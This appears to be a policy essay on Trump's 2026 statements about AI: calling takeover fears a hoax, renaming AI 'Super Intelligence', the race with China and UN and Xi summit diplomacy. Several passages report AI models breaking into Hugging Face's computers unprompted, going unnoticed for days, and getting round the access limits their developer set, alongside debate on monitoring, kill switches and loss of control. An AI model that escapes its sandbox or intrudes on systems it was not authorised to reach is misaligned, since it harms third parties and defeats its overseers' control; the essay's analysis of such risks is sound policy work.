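Others have made a better case against the fear than Trump did. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates told NBC News that "we're not yet at the point" where AI systems "autonomously grab computers and can't be shut down". Giella reports that Gates wanted policymakers to concentrate on mandatory monitoring instead of kill switches, and thought the debate showed how "nontechnical" some people were. Gates has also predicted that AI could kill a billion people, which makes him fairly credible on the narrower claim that today's systems remain within human control. Despite that prediction, Trump insisted on September 29 that Gates was all in on AI.

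The attack on Hugging Face bears out only part of what Gates said. The models broke into another company's computers without anyone telling them to, but nothing suggests that they resisted being turned off once people knew what they were doing. For days, nobody knew. That supports Gates's preference for monitoring, because a kill switch is of little use until somebody realises it is needed.

Huang's position was also more careful than Trump's, although the two men seemed to agree on the phone. He called predictions that AI could end the world "not grounded in science" and thought the panic had created a false choice between moving fast and being safe. But he praised Coxon's "great courage", said that organisations should take whistleblowers seriously, and thought a company should pause or pace its work if it felt out of control. These last remarks suggest that he did not consider the fear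 entirely a hoax.

Some researchers doubt the takeover story for reasons unrelated to China or the midterms. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that people confuse a system's intelligence with its power. A very capable model can do only what its access to computers, money and institutions allows, and people decide how much access to give it. They think ordinary precautions, such as monitoring, fail-safes and narrow permissions, can keep a model in check even if its aims are not quite right. This is probably the strongest argument available to Trump's side. In July, OpenAI's models found a way around the limits it had tried to place on their access. That weakens the argument but doesn't refute it, since one failed sandbox doesn't prove that effective ones are impossible.

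All of this supports Trump's statement in Ireland that the fear is exaggerated, but not his calling it a hoax. A hoax is a deliberate deception, so proving one requires showing that the people giving the warnings do not believe them, not only that the warnings are mistaken. Sacks's theory of a coordinated "psyop" would meet that requirement if there were evidence for it, but the existing evidence mostly points the other way. Coxon, who resigned from a leading AI company, wrote that "the people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all". Amodei, Altman and Musk are rivals who would normally be glad to see one another embarrassed. They may all be wrong, and they may see some advantage in giving the same warning, but it would be strange if none of them believed it.

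The label "Democratic hoax" doesn't fit the politics either. John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, introduced a bill in September that would have required developers to install a way for humans to shut their systems down. The Senate blocked it. Another Republican, Mike Lawler, joined the Democrat Josh Gottheimer in proposing the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would set national standards for tracking AI agents and revoking their access.

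Trump also argued against a version of the fear that is easier to dismiss, in which robots march into cities as in a film. Amodei had warned about software agents hijacking computers, and similar agents had already broken into another company's systems. One can think his forecast far too confident without finding it absurd. By responding to the robot version, Trump avoided having to say what he thought of the July attack.

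### Does "hoax" contradict 2024?

Trump's 2026 claim that the fear of losing control of AI is a hoax mostly does not contradict his earlier warnings about the technology. His example of the danger in February 2024 was a faked endorsement, The Washington Times reported, and he had never warned that people could lose control of AI.

One complication is that the first "hoax" post covers not only AI taking over the world but also "all other things bad". Read literally, that would include the fake videos he had called so scary and the bank hackers he had discussed in April, so he would be contradicting himself. He was more likely adding words for emphasis. A week later he was promising to be careful, which he would be unlikely to do if he thought nothing bad could come of AI.

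The other is the kill switch, which he agreed in April should exist. In September he said that the only control AI needed was a president like himself. The two statements are hard to reconcile, unless he thinks of the president as the person who presses the switch. But he changed only the remedy he accepted, since he had not admitted in April that a machine might one day not stop when told to.

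## What he means by "Super Intelligence"

On September 22, 2026, eight days after calling the fear of an AI takeover a hoax, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States would now call AI "super intelligence". He almost certainly meant something more ordinary than what researchers have long called "superintelligence", the kind of machine that most worries people who believe in an AI takeover. If he had used the term in the researchers' sense, he would have been promoting what he had just told people not to fear.

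### The technical meaning

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known definition in *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes a superintelligence as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". A chess program that beats every human player isn't a superintelligence, because it can only play chess. A system slightly better than people at everything wouldn't qualify either, because the margin has to be large. The definition doesn't specify how such a system works or what aims it has. It could be perfectly obedient, though much of Bostrom's book is about how hard that would be to ensure.

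In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which later welcomed Trump's "kill switch" remark, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. It described superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The ban would last until most scientists agreed that it could be developed safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supported developing it. The signatories included the eminent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Steve Bannon, Trump's chief strategist in 2017. The word was therefore already in political use, and not only on the left, almost a year before Trump adopted his version.

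Neither definition comes with a test, so people can disagree about whether a given system qualifies. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the leading AI companies have several definitions of their own, though the word typically refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Under all these definitions, artificial superintelligence would be at most a small subset of AI, because most AI plainly doesn't qualify.

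### What he has against "artificial"

Trump objected to the name "artificial intelligence" before he adopted "Super Intelligence". At an AI summit in Washington on July 23, 2025, he said that he couldn't stand the name, that he disliked anything artificial, and that somebody should change it. He said the technology was not artificial but "genius".

He gave the same reason at the UN fourteen months later. The word "artificial", he said, "makes it sound fake, and it is not fake", according to the transcript in Slashdot's *Trump Denounces Attempts to Control AI, Wants It Renamed 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). He called the technology "amazing", added that "we have to be careful", and said the new name was "much more accurate". He said all official American documents would use it, and he hoped other countries' documents would too.

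"Artificial" can mean fake, as in artificial flowers, or made by people, as in artificial light, which is real light. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) recounts that the computer scientist John McCarthy used "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal for a research workshop at Dartmouth College. He presumably intended the second sense. Trump is right that the name can mislead, but he objects that it undersells the product, and he replaces "artificial" with a word of praise. Bostrom uses "super" to mean above human beings, while Trump seems to use it to mean very good.

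After the speech he asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and was apparently content with either. Stanciuc reports that "super" won 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes, and that the subsequent executive order mentions no other consultation. Voters could not choose to keep the old name, so the poll is little evidence of whether they wanted a change. "Superior" would have been the more revealing choice, because people would ask what the intelligence is superior to.

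### The executive order

On September 29 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). It directs executive departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law allows. Existing regulations, contracts and grants can keep the old terms, and statutes keep them unless Congress amends them.

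The order also defines Super Intelligence as the "technologies and systems encompassed by the term 'artificial intelligence'" in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* reproduces. The Act's definition covers any machine-based system that works towards objectives set by people and can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". For the federal government, Super Intelligence therefore now includes spam filters, which predict which messages are junk, and online shop software that recommends shoes.

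The order's reasons do not fit this definition very well. Giella quotes a passage saying that "today's frontier systems" do much more than imitate or automate pieces of human intelligence, and that as they improve they increasingly represent "a new era of Super Intelligence". This is a fairly reasonable claim about the most capable models, but the order applies the name to everything "AI" covered. The new name might be more accurate than "AI", as Trump says it is, if it meant only the best systems, but it is less accurate for simpler ones such as spam filters.

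Even the passage about frontier systems doesn't describe superintelligence in the technical sense. It describes these systems as amplifying "human ingenuity" and helping Americans achieve what was previously impossible in science and medicine, so people still do the work, with better tools. Bostrom's definition is about a system that would outperform people at that work.

The broad definition may be temporary. The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days, or until November 28, to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence for Congress. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, an analysis for privacy professionals, notes that the proposal must also address possible changes to existing references to AI in federal statutes. A new definition could reserve the name for the most powerful systems, which would bring it closer to the technical term. It could also just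 replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence."

The law firm Wiley expected roughly the second kind of definition. Its alert, *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), suggests that the definition would probably reflect the themes of a speech Kratsios gave to the UN Security Council the day after Trump's address. Those themes were economic growth, scientific discovery, national competitiveness, testing models and catching people who misuse them. All of them apply to ordinary AI that has not surpassed human abilities.

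### The posts that followed

Trump has since greatly overstated the change, treating the new name as close to compulsory. Compton (2026) reported for Fox Business, in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, that the order made it the government's "preferred term". But on October 27 Trump asked when the Wall Street Journal would start using "SI" and promised that "in short order" the government would be "officially BANNING" the term AI "in all relevant documents, and everything else".

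EconoTimes' *Trump Pledges to Ban ‘AI’ Term, While Existing Order Covers Federal Agencies* (2026) pointed out that the post gave no date and no means of enforcement. It also reported that the Energy Department had told its staff two weeks earlier that the existing order covered the department's own official materials and that those already published did not need to be updated.

At the end of November, Trump asked on Truth Social for somebody to explain the right name to Shannon Bream, a Fox News presenter who had kept saying "artificial" on the air. He wrote that Paul Atkins, the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), would "soon be making that term mandatory" because "he likes ACCURACY in language!" Tangermann (2026) quotes the post in *Trump Furious That Nobody Is Calling AI by His Dingbat New Name*.

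Trump did not say who would have to use the term. The SEC regulates the securities markets, so it might try to dictate the wording of listed companies' filings, but it has no authority over what television presenters call the technology. Giella reports that in another post Trump described people who keep saying "artificial intelligence" as "the enemy".

These posts never define Super Intelligence, but they suggest that Trump uses it as another name for AI. In the October post he called "Artificial Intelligence (AI)" a "very bad and inaccurate name" and gave "SI" as the right one. He made the same correction when Bream was talking about AI.

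### Four sentences read both ways

Trump came close to defining the term in the UN speech, when he said "Whoever wins AI" and then corrected himself with "and now I say, whoever wins SI". He was swapping one label for another in a thought he already had. Readers can test his other sentences by replacing "Super Intelligence" first with AI and then with a machine far better than people at nearly everything, to see which fits.

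Trump told the UN that every major new technology "brings challenges" and that Super Intelligence "is no exception". This is a sensible platitude if he means AI in general, but a strange understatement if he means a machine that outthinks all of humanity, since no earlier technology could have replaced the people dealing with its challenges. A committed optimist might still say it, but would probably feel the need to explain why.

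He ended the passage by saying that America "leads the world in Super Intelligence" and would go on leading it. If he meant AI in general, this is his usual boast. If he meant superintelligence in the technical sense, he would be saying that it already exists, that several countries have it and that America's is the best. He had just promised that the Department of Justice would watch Super Intelligence closely, which suggests he was talking about something that already exists, though he might conceivably have meant that America leads the race to build superintelligence.

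Trump's most alarming-sounding post came in early November. "I am 100 percent in favor of Super Intelligence (SI)," he wrote, and said he would work with the many states "that want to become RICH by having them". The next sentence, also quoted in *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (Previty, 2026), was "They are GOLD". The plural is odd whether he meant AI in general or superintelligence in the technical sense. People don't talk about a state having several AIs, and in the technical sense he would be offering each state several superhuman minds.

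"Them" probably means data centres. Previty notes that the post appeared while people were objecting to data centres' use of electricity and water and their effect on local economies. A state can also get rich, or hope to, by hosting a few of them. Trump's strongest endorsement of "Super Intelligence" therefore seems to be an argument about where to build data centres.

Trump's remark on December 4 fits the technical sense best. He said that he liked the word "super" because the technology is "not artificial, it's super", then added that it "might be too super" at times, so people had to be "a little bit careful". Much of this is wordplay on his own brand name, but "too super" has to mean something like "too powerful", since a thing cannot be too excellent.

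This worry differs from his 2024 concern about deepfakes, which was about the people making them. Here he treats the capability itself as the problem, but he did not say what would go wrong. He could have been thinking of models that are too good at hacking, as his officials had been in April, in which case the danger would again be criminals using a powerful tool. The phrase "a little bit careful" is weak evidence that he feared losing control of AI.

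### Whether he expects machines to surpass people

People who use the technical term usually have a specific forecast in mind. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently warned that superintelligence was coming soon. He found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of something a thousand times smarter than people in every field, and urged leaders not to hand society over to AI.

Trump's remarks about Super Intelligence contain nothing comparable. In the renaming passage of the UN speech, he predicted that the technology would be bigger than the Industrial Revolution or the internet. That is a forecast of how much it will change the economy, and the Industrial Revolution changed the economy without machines that could think. In his October and November posts and his December remark, he did not say that machines would become more intelligent than people or give a date for it.

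The closest he has come to describing superintelligence is probably his prediction to Logan Paul in 2024 that AI would end speechwriting as a profession. He was comparing AI with people and thought AI would do better, but he was talking about one job, and he was delighted. Superintelligence would mean AI doing better at nearly every kind of mental work, including the president's, and he has given no sign of expecting that. His claim in September that AI needed only a strong and smart president assumes that the president will still be clever enough to manage it.

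The reason Trump has given each time for the name "Super Intelligence" is that "artificial" sounds fake, so his choice of name isn't evidence that he privately expects more than he says. He may still expect more. He often talks with people who make such forecasts, and a president who believed them would have reasons to keep quiet.

### Who uses the name, and who refuses

White House spokesperson Liz Huston defended the name, saying that the country leading the world in the technology should use "a name that reflects the full promise and opportunities" of it. That is a fair marketing reason to change the name, but it doesn't support Trump's claim that the new one is more accurate, because "promise" refers to what the technology may become.

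Guy Zidkia, who runs the company mylo AI, gave Giella a more interesting defence of the term. He defined superintelligence much as Bostrom does, as intelligence that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field, and said that adopting the term "acknowledges the direction" in which AI is already moving. He thus treats the name as a forecast. But if the forecast is right, Trump has named the technology after the stage at which Wang and others think people could lose control of it. Trump calls that fear a hoax, so he can hardly accept Zidkia's defence.

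Technology executives have mostly gone along with the new name. The heads or senior figures of six companies signed a voluntary accord on "Super Intelligence" on the day Trump signed the order, and in October Musk threatened to rename his AI business SpaceXSI. Tangermann, whose article is openly contemptuous of Trump, calls the term "little more than a loyalty test". Trump lent this charge some support at the UN when he said of the new name, "Let's see if I have any power. Maybe I do and maybe I don't." He was joking, at least partly, but he has also called people "the enemy" for using the old name, which is harder to take as a joke. But he had disliked the word "artificial" for more than a year before the new name could have served as a test of loyalty.

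Politico suggested another motive in a report quoted by Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), which was to rebrand the technology while people were calling for limits on it. The timing fits, since he acted on a fourteen-month-old complaint within ten days of the argument over a slowdown. But "super" is an odd word to reassure people with, because it makes the technology sound more powerful and is the word his opponents use for the version they fear most. The rebranding makes more sense if he was thinking of the many voters who have never heard the technical term and simply think "super" sounds good.

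Democrats in office have refused to use the name. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed an order the day after Trump's order telling state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", whatever term the federal government uses. Lawyers' objections may matter more in practice. Dickey warns that organisations will have to manage two vocabularies that sometimes refer to the same systems and sometimes may not. Wiley makes a similar point about federal language diverging from state laws, international standards and companies' own compliance rules.

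Even the federal government has been inconsistent. Giella found that agencies were mostly complying but that both names appeared on their websites. On the State Department's page about Pax Silica, a programme to strengthen the supply chain for AI, the programme is described as a flagship effort on "Super Intelligence", but "AI" appears four times further down. The Energy Department announced awards to advance Super Intelligence for science, but half of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their descriptions. The web page with the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the renaming has a menu entry about how the president will "Lead the World in AI".

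Trump also slips back into the old name. Minutes after renaming the technology at the UN, he complained about people who say that "AI is going to kill us all". He had used the new name when talking about America's lead in the technology, but used the old one when talking about people's fear of it. He was repeating a post from the day before, so he may only have been reading out old text.

### What happens to a ban on superintelligence

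On September 23, the day after the speech, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to outlaw superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Roll Call described them as drawing a line at "one type of AI", which assumes that superintelligence is a type of AI. Trump uses the word for all AI, so in his vocabulary the same bill would sound like a plan to ban chatbots, spam filters and the software that reads medical scans.

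A Trump supporter who hears that Sanders wants to ban superintelligence could therefore believe that the senator wants to ban the assistant on their phone. Conversely, someone who knows only the technical meaning could read that the president is "100 percent in favor of Super Intelligence" and conclude that he wants machines to overtake humanity, when he was probably urging states to accept data centres.

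The two positions are compatible, because a person could favour AI, data centres included, and still want to prohibit building a machine that nobody could control. Most people who signed the October 2025 statement would presumably agree, since it opened by praising what AI tools might do for health and prosperity. Trump makes that position hard to state by giving the whole technology the name of its most extreme form. In early December, for example, Sanders asked Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. In the official federal vocabulary, that would be a request to pause advanced "Super Intelligence" and ban superintelligence, with nearly the same name for two different things.

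Critics of the bill have a better argument that doesn't depend on the new name. The bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, and the libertarian magazine Reason argued in November, in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, that it would cover models people already use. If that is right, the ban goes further than its title suggests. But showing this requires comparing the list of traits with existing systems. If "superintelligence" is used as Trump uses it, any bill with the word in its title would appear to cover today's AI, even if it affected nothing now in use.

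Trump would presumably oppose the bill under any name, as he told the UN that he was "not going to stifle growth" of the technology. The name is a practical problem for Congress and the agencies that advise it. On December 1 Ted Lieu, the Democrat who worked on the AI Kill Switch Act, guaranteed that from next year Congress would not call AI "SI" unless it was talking about a frontier model "close to, or has reached, the high bar of super intelligence". If Lieu is right, a committee holding a hearing on the ban will use the term for a handful of systems at most, while the officials testifying will be under orders to use it for all AI systems.

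## Winning: the race with China and international control

Trump's usual reason for refusing to slow AI down is that the United States is in a race with China. "Whoever wins with AI wins," he told reporters in Ireland in September 2026, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Later that month he told the United Nations that whoever wins Super Intelligence "wins". The race is a better argument than calling the fear a hoax, because it could be right even if everyone who warns about AI is honest. It would also explain why he resists international limits on a technology he admits needs care.

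### What he said, 2024 to 2026

Trump made this argument before his second presidency. On Logan Paul's podcast in June 2024, he said AI was going to happen anyway, so the United States had to "take the lead over China", which he called the primary threat. He then talked about how much electricity this would need.

On January 21, 2025, his first full day back in office, Trump announced Stargate, a venture in which OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle planned to invest up to $500 billion in AI data centres. He called China a competitor and said he wanted the technology to be in America. Two days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" but didn't mention China or a race.

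The following week American technology shares plunged because DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had released a model that seemed to rival the best American ones at a much lower cost. Trump told House Republicans in Florida that this should be a "wake-up call" for American industry. But he also called it a positive development, since American companies could use cheaper methods too. So on this occasion he wasn't thinking of AI purely as a race, in which a rival's progress is bad news.

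In July 2025, Trump told an energy summit in Pittsburgh that America's destiny included being "the world's number one superpower in artificial intelligence" and that it was "way ahead of China". UnHerd's *Trump could lose AI race by clinging to coal* (2025) disputes the claim about China and reports that he also admitted AI had at first been "not my thing". On July 23, at a Washington summit called "Winning the AI Race", he said that America had started the race and was going to win it.

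Trump has held this position since. In November 2025 he warned that separate state rules could let China overtake the United States, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Claims Overregulation Will Allow China To Beat US* (2025). National Herald's *Donald Trump touts AI lead, hits China and Europe on energy* describes a White House roundtable on data centres' electricity costs, where he presented AI as the key to military and economic supremacy. He told CNBC that "whoever's number one is going to really win the race", according to IANS's *Trump says US must win AI race*. In a clip transcribed in Grabien's *Trump: 'We're Beating China in A.I.'*, he said that "whoever wins the AI race is going to win AI".

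The last two remarks are close to tautologies. The September version is more substantive because it implies that leading in AI will settle something larger, presumably which country is richest and strongest. But it justifies refusing to slow down only if several other assumptions hold: there is a single race with a finish, the winner keeps what it wins, slowing down means losing, and losing is worse than anything the technology itself might do. Trump seldom defends any of these.

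### One race or several

Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) says that building an atomic bomb before Hitler and putting a man on the Moon were goals everyone could understand. Nobody has set a comparable goal for AI. The closest the industry has come is a machine smarter than people, but no two companies or experts agree on what "smart" means.

Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, has proposed a way to measure who is winning. He says the race covers chips, models and applications, that the aim is for most of the world to use American versions of all three, and that "the metric is market share". One way to calculate it would be to count how much text and other data people process with each country's models, but this is very hard to do, especially for Chinese technology, according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). Market share also gives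 the race no end point, because a country with 60 per cent of the market this year could have 40 per cent in five years.

Who is ahead depends on the measure. Bloomberg's *Trump Blurs State-Private Boundaries in AI Battle* (2025) reported a consensus in Washington that the United States was leading, but said this depended on how one defined the race. Tuquero (2026), in *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI*, rated Trump's claim half true. The experts Tuquero consulted thought that America had a commanding lead in chip quality and quantity, but that its models were only a few months ahead and that China had advantages in talent and electricity generation. Trump has said AI needs electricity most, so China may be ahead by one of his own measures.

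In his defence, these contests are connected. Better chips make it possible to train better models, which attract customers, whose money pays for more chips. A big enough lead in chips might eventually produce a lead in the other contests. The Hill found in 2025 that outside observers generally did not think the administration was exaggerating the race or its importance. Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush Securities, called it "an AI arms race". That may be a better comparison, but arms races don't usually have a finishing line. The United States and the Soviet Union competed in nuclear weapons for four decades and signed treaties to limit them during that time.

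### Whether anybody can win for good

The best argument that the AI race has a finish line comes from people Trump disagrees with. If the recursive self-improvement Amodei describes took off, the first country to achieve it might advance so quickly that no other country could catch up. A lead of a few months would then become permanent, and "whoever wins AI wins" would be literally true.

But this argument depends on machines becoming far more capable than the people supervising them, which is also the main reason to fear losing control of them. Someone could accept the argument without sharing that fear, for instance by believing that such machines would stay obedient however capable they became. Trump has not argued this, and he has shown no sign of expecting such machines, although his slogan makes most sense if they are coming.

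Trump's own comparisons, with the Industrial Revolution and the internet, suggest that winning would bring large gains but not a permanent lead. Britain led the Industrial Revolution and became rich and powerful, but Germany and the United States had overtaken it in much of heavy industry by the early twentieth century. American companies led the internet and still profit greatly from it, but China built internet giants of its own. The title of a Stanford-hosted essay on the AI race, *America Is Winning the Race for Global AI Primacy—for Now*, also implies that the American lead may be temporary.

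The administration's July 2025 action plan makes the more modest argument that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain economically and militarily. This is plausible, because a bank or health service that has built its systems on American chips and models would find it expensive to switch. The suppliers would then have some influence over the rules, and could keep it for a long time without winning the race outright.

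The lead in models is harder to keep. Rivals can study what a new system does, hire people who understand it, and copy whatever its makers publish. Experts cited by Tuquero in January 2026 said China was a few months behind. After the Hugging Face attack in July, Perrigo estimated that open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, were three to six months behind. If both estimates are roughly right, the gap barely changed during half a year of very fast progress.

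But even a few months could matter a great deal. The first government to have models like those that broke into Hugging Face could look for and repair weaknesses in its own banks and power stations, or attack a rival's. China's minister of state security evidently had this in mind when he warned about American models. This is probably the strongest evidence for Trump's side, because it doesn't depend on superintelligence or forecasts about the distant future.

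But if an advantage like that has to be won again every few months, there will never be a day when the United States has won and can start being careful. Anyone who accepts the race as a reason not to slow down this year would have the same reason next year, when the models will be more powerful.

### Would slowing down mean losing?

As he left the White House on September 26, 2026, Trump told reporters that the country "is not going to be putting on brakes". According to Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), he said his critics wanted to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot".

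A large lead weakens Trump's argument against a pause, because a country that is far ahead can lose some time and still be ahead. If the lead is only a few months, as Tuquero's experts think, a long pause by America alone could use it up, but then Trump has been exaggerating the lead.

Amodei accepts part of Trump's argument. According to ABC News, when Amodei called for a slower pace, he also warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, "creating significant national security risk". The two men are therefore closer than Trump's posts suggest on whether falling behind would matter. They disagree about how long the country can safely delay and whether anyone could persuade China to slow down too.

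Trump has also accepted some delays himself, including the vetting period in his June 2026 order. His administration stalled the release of Anthropic's Mythos, according to *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026). He has also let Nvidia sell some advanced chips to China, which is hard to reconcile with the aim of dominance. None of this would make sense if every lost month risked defeat. He may think delays are safe only when he controls them, which would fit his claim that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong president.

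The joint slowdown that Coxon suggested would be different because it could leave the United States in front. A freeze might even appeal more to the country that is ahead than to the one behind. The best objection is that China might cheat. Satellites can count missile silos and probably find a very large data centre, but they can't show what kind of model someone is training inside it. China could also use the pause to make better chips, the area where it is furthest behind. Amodei's proposal allows for the risk of cheating by limiting any agreement with authoritarian governments to what can be verified. It is still unclear how much can be, and Trump would have a good case against a joint slowdown if it turned out to be very little.

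### The danger of losing and the danger of the technology

Trump doesn't really weigh the danger of AI against the danger of losing to China. He calls the danger of AI a hoax, and if its probability is zero, even a slightly better chance of beating China is worth having.

If the probability of disaster is above zero, going faster makes sense only if the extra chance of winning, times the value of winning, exceeds the extra chance of disaster, times the harm it would do. If, for illustration, a disaster would be twenty times as bad as losing to China, then going faster has to add more than twenty percentage points to the chance of winning for each point it adds to the chance of disaster. ABC News reports that a top safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at 10 per cent. Many people consider that far too high, but in this example racing would be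 a doubtful bet even if it added only a tenth of that risk.

The ratio of twenty is open to dispute. Someone who thinks losing would mean living under Chinese domination forever might consider it almost as bad as a catastrophe and would accept much more risk, while someone who expects to lose only some export markets would accept very little. Trump has not said much about what losing would be like, beyond the loss of economic and military supremacy, so it is hard to know what ratio he would use.

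His side can reply that American restraint might not make anyone much safer. If Chinese developers would build the same dangerous system six months later, going fast would add little risk, and slowing down would leave a less friendly government in charge of the system. This is a good argument against the United States slowing down alone, but it is also an argument for talking to China, because it depends on the premise that an accident in a Chinese laboratory could harm Americans.

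Analysts likewise told ABC News that out-of-control AI is, in theory, a threat to both powers, but they did not expect much cooperation soon. Sarah Kreps, director of the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, said that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but have also declared AI's value for competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

### Two speeches at the United Nations

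On September 23, 2025, Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons, by developing an AI verification system that everyone could trust. He said he hoped the UN would play a constructive role. He also said AI might be one of the great things ever but "also can be dangerous", without specifying the danger.

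The convention has no inspection system, so he was addressing a real gap, but he did not explain how software would find a secret laboratory. Other governments would "trust" the system's findings only if they could check how it worked and whether anyone could make it overlook or invent violations. They would need to agree on standards for at least this one AI system.

A year later, on September 22, 2026, he told the same assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" for AI. News reports differ on what the scheme was meant to do. Borenstein's Associated Press report, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (2026), and Slashdot's transcript both quote him as saying it was "to control for the artificial intelligence being spoken of so much". Revell (2026), in *Trump rebrands AI, rejects 'globalist scheme' to control tech*, summarised this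 as a scheme to "rein in" AI. AFP's *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026) says he rejected "international supervision", and Roytburg wrote of "international oversight".

The differences matter a little, because an international body could supervise AI companies, by inspecting them and publishing its findings, without having the control needed to stop them. Taken literally, Trump rejected only control. He would probably object to most supervision too, since "any attempt" is sweeping and he wasn't making fine distinctions. But his words do not rule out something as limited as exchanging warnings, which his government agreed to do with China that same week.

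He was responding to several proposals at once. Less than an hour earlier, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had called for the "responsible pacing of AI" and said that killer robots must have no place in the future. The leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries had urged binding safety measures, which neither the United States nor China supported. Altman, Amodei and the head of Hugging Face were due to brief the Security Council the next day. A new UN scientific report, in Borenstein's summary, warned of a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm.

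"Globalist scheme" is a poor description of much of this. Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, listed three options, to compete, cooperate or slow down, and said he preferred cooperation. Binding measures would be a bigger step, and a president could reasonably refuse, on grounds of sovereignty, to let other countries set limits for American companies, whether or not there was a scheme.

Henry Hoffmann, who chairs the computer science department at the University of Chicago, told Borenstein that one speaker had turned the issue into "a science-fiction movie" and the other into "a nonissue". He said the interesting debate is about which mechanisms would give people control over powerful autonomous systems. His criticism is slightly unfair to Guterres, whose "killer robots" seem to have been weapons that choose their own targets, which engineers can already build. It is a fair criticism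 of Trump, who told the assembly that the people worried about AI think "robots are going to attack us". The only mechanism Trump discussed was American law enforcement.

The two speeches are mostly about different things, though they look like a reversal. In 2025 Trump wanted to use AI to inspect for biological weapons, while the 2026 speech dealt with other people's wish to inspect AI itself. Weapons inspections would demand little of the United States, because it gave up biological weapons in 1969, but inspecting AI would restrict a technology Trump wants the country to dominate. American policy on international control of AI doesn't seem to have changed. The day after Trump's 2025 speech, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI, and Trump said much the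 same in 2026.

He also conceded some danger in both speeches, telling the 2026 assembly that "we have to be careful". His treatment of people who were afraid changed more. In 2025 he was already attacking climate policy, calling the carbon footprint "a hoax", according to the United Nations summary of that speech. But he raised the danger of AI separately, as something "a lot of people" might reasonably mention. By 2026 he was calling those who warn about AI and those who warn about the climate the "same group of people".

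### Before and after the meeting with Xi

Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25, 2026. On the morning of the 24th, before their main talks, Trump wrote that Super Intelligence would be "a big topic of discussion" but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is". He added, "That is China's position also." Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes the post alongside a Bloomberg report that Trump expected no move towards guardrails at the summit.

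Trump was about half right about China. Xi said in his opening remarks that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", which Trump had not been saying. But Xi wasn't asking for a slowdown. Al Jazeera's *Trump hails 'very productive' talks with China's Xi* (2026) reported that both leaders had rejected calls from American technology companies to slow down.

On the 25th Trump posted that "tremendous things will be happening", without giving details. The only thing he reported about AI was that Xi "seemed to like" the name Super Intelligence. Late that night the White House published a list of what the two sides had agreed to, including a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents.

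The Chinese government confirmed both, but its statement, printed with the American one in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), has "AI" wherever the American one has "SI". The White House said the two sides had agreed to use the new name, but China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects" the American choice. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the state news agency Xinhua, also used "AI" throughout.

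The next day Trump played down the subject, telling reporters, "We didn't spend that much time talking about it." Two days earlier he had predicted that it would be a big topic. Asked about cooperation, he said, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot," and added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

If "integrate" means combining the two countries' research, he was refusing something that hardly anyone had proposed. Lawmakers and experts had hoped for a safety agreement, which need not involve handing over technology. His refusal is also compatible with the new channel. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that some people likened the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Washington and Moscow continued to compete after setting up that hotline in 1963.

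Trump's remark about not opening up is harder to reconcile with the channel. A useful warning about an incident has to include what the system did, and a rival can learn from that something about what the system can do. If OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face had happened after the summit, a full account to Beijing would have described a new method of breaking into computers. Berkowitz reports that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. Unless officials settle that, Trump's attitude could mean that the two sides share very little through it.

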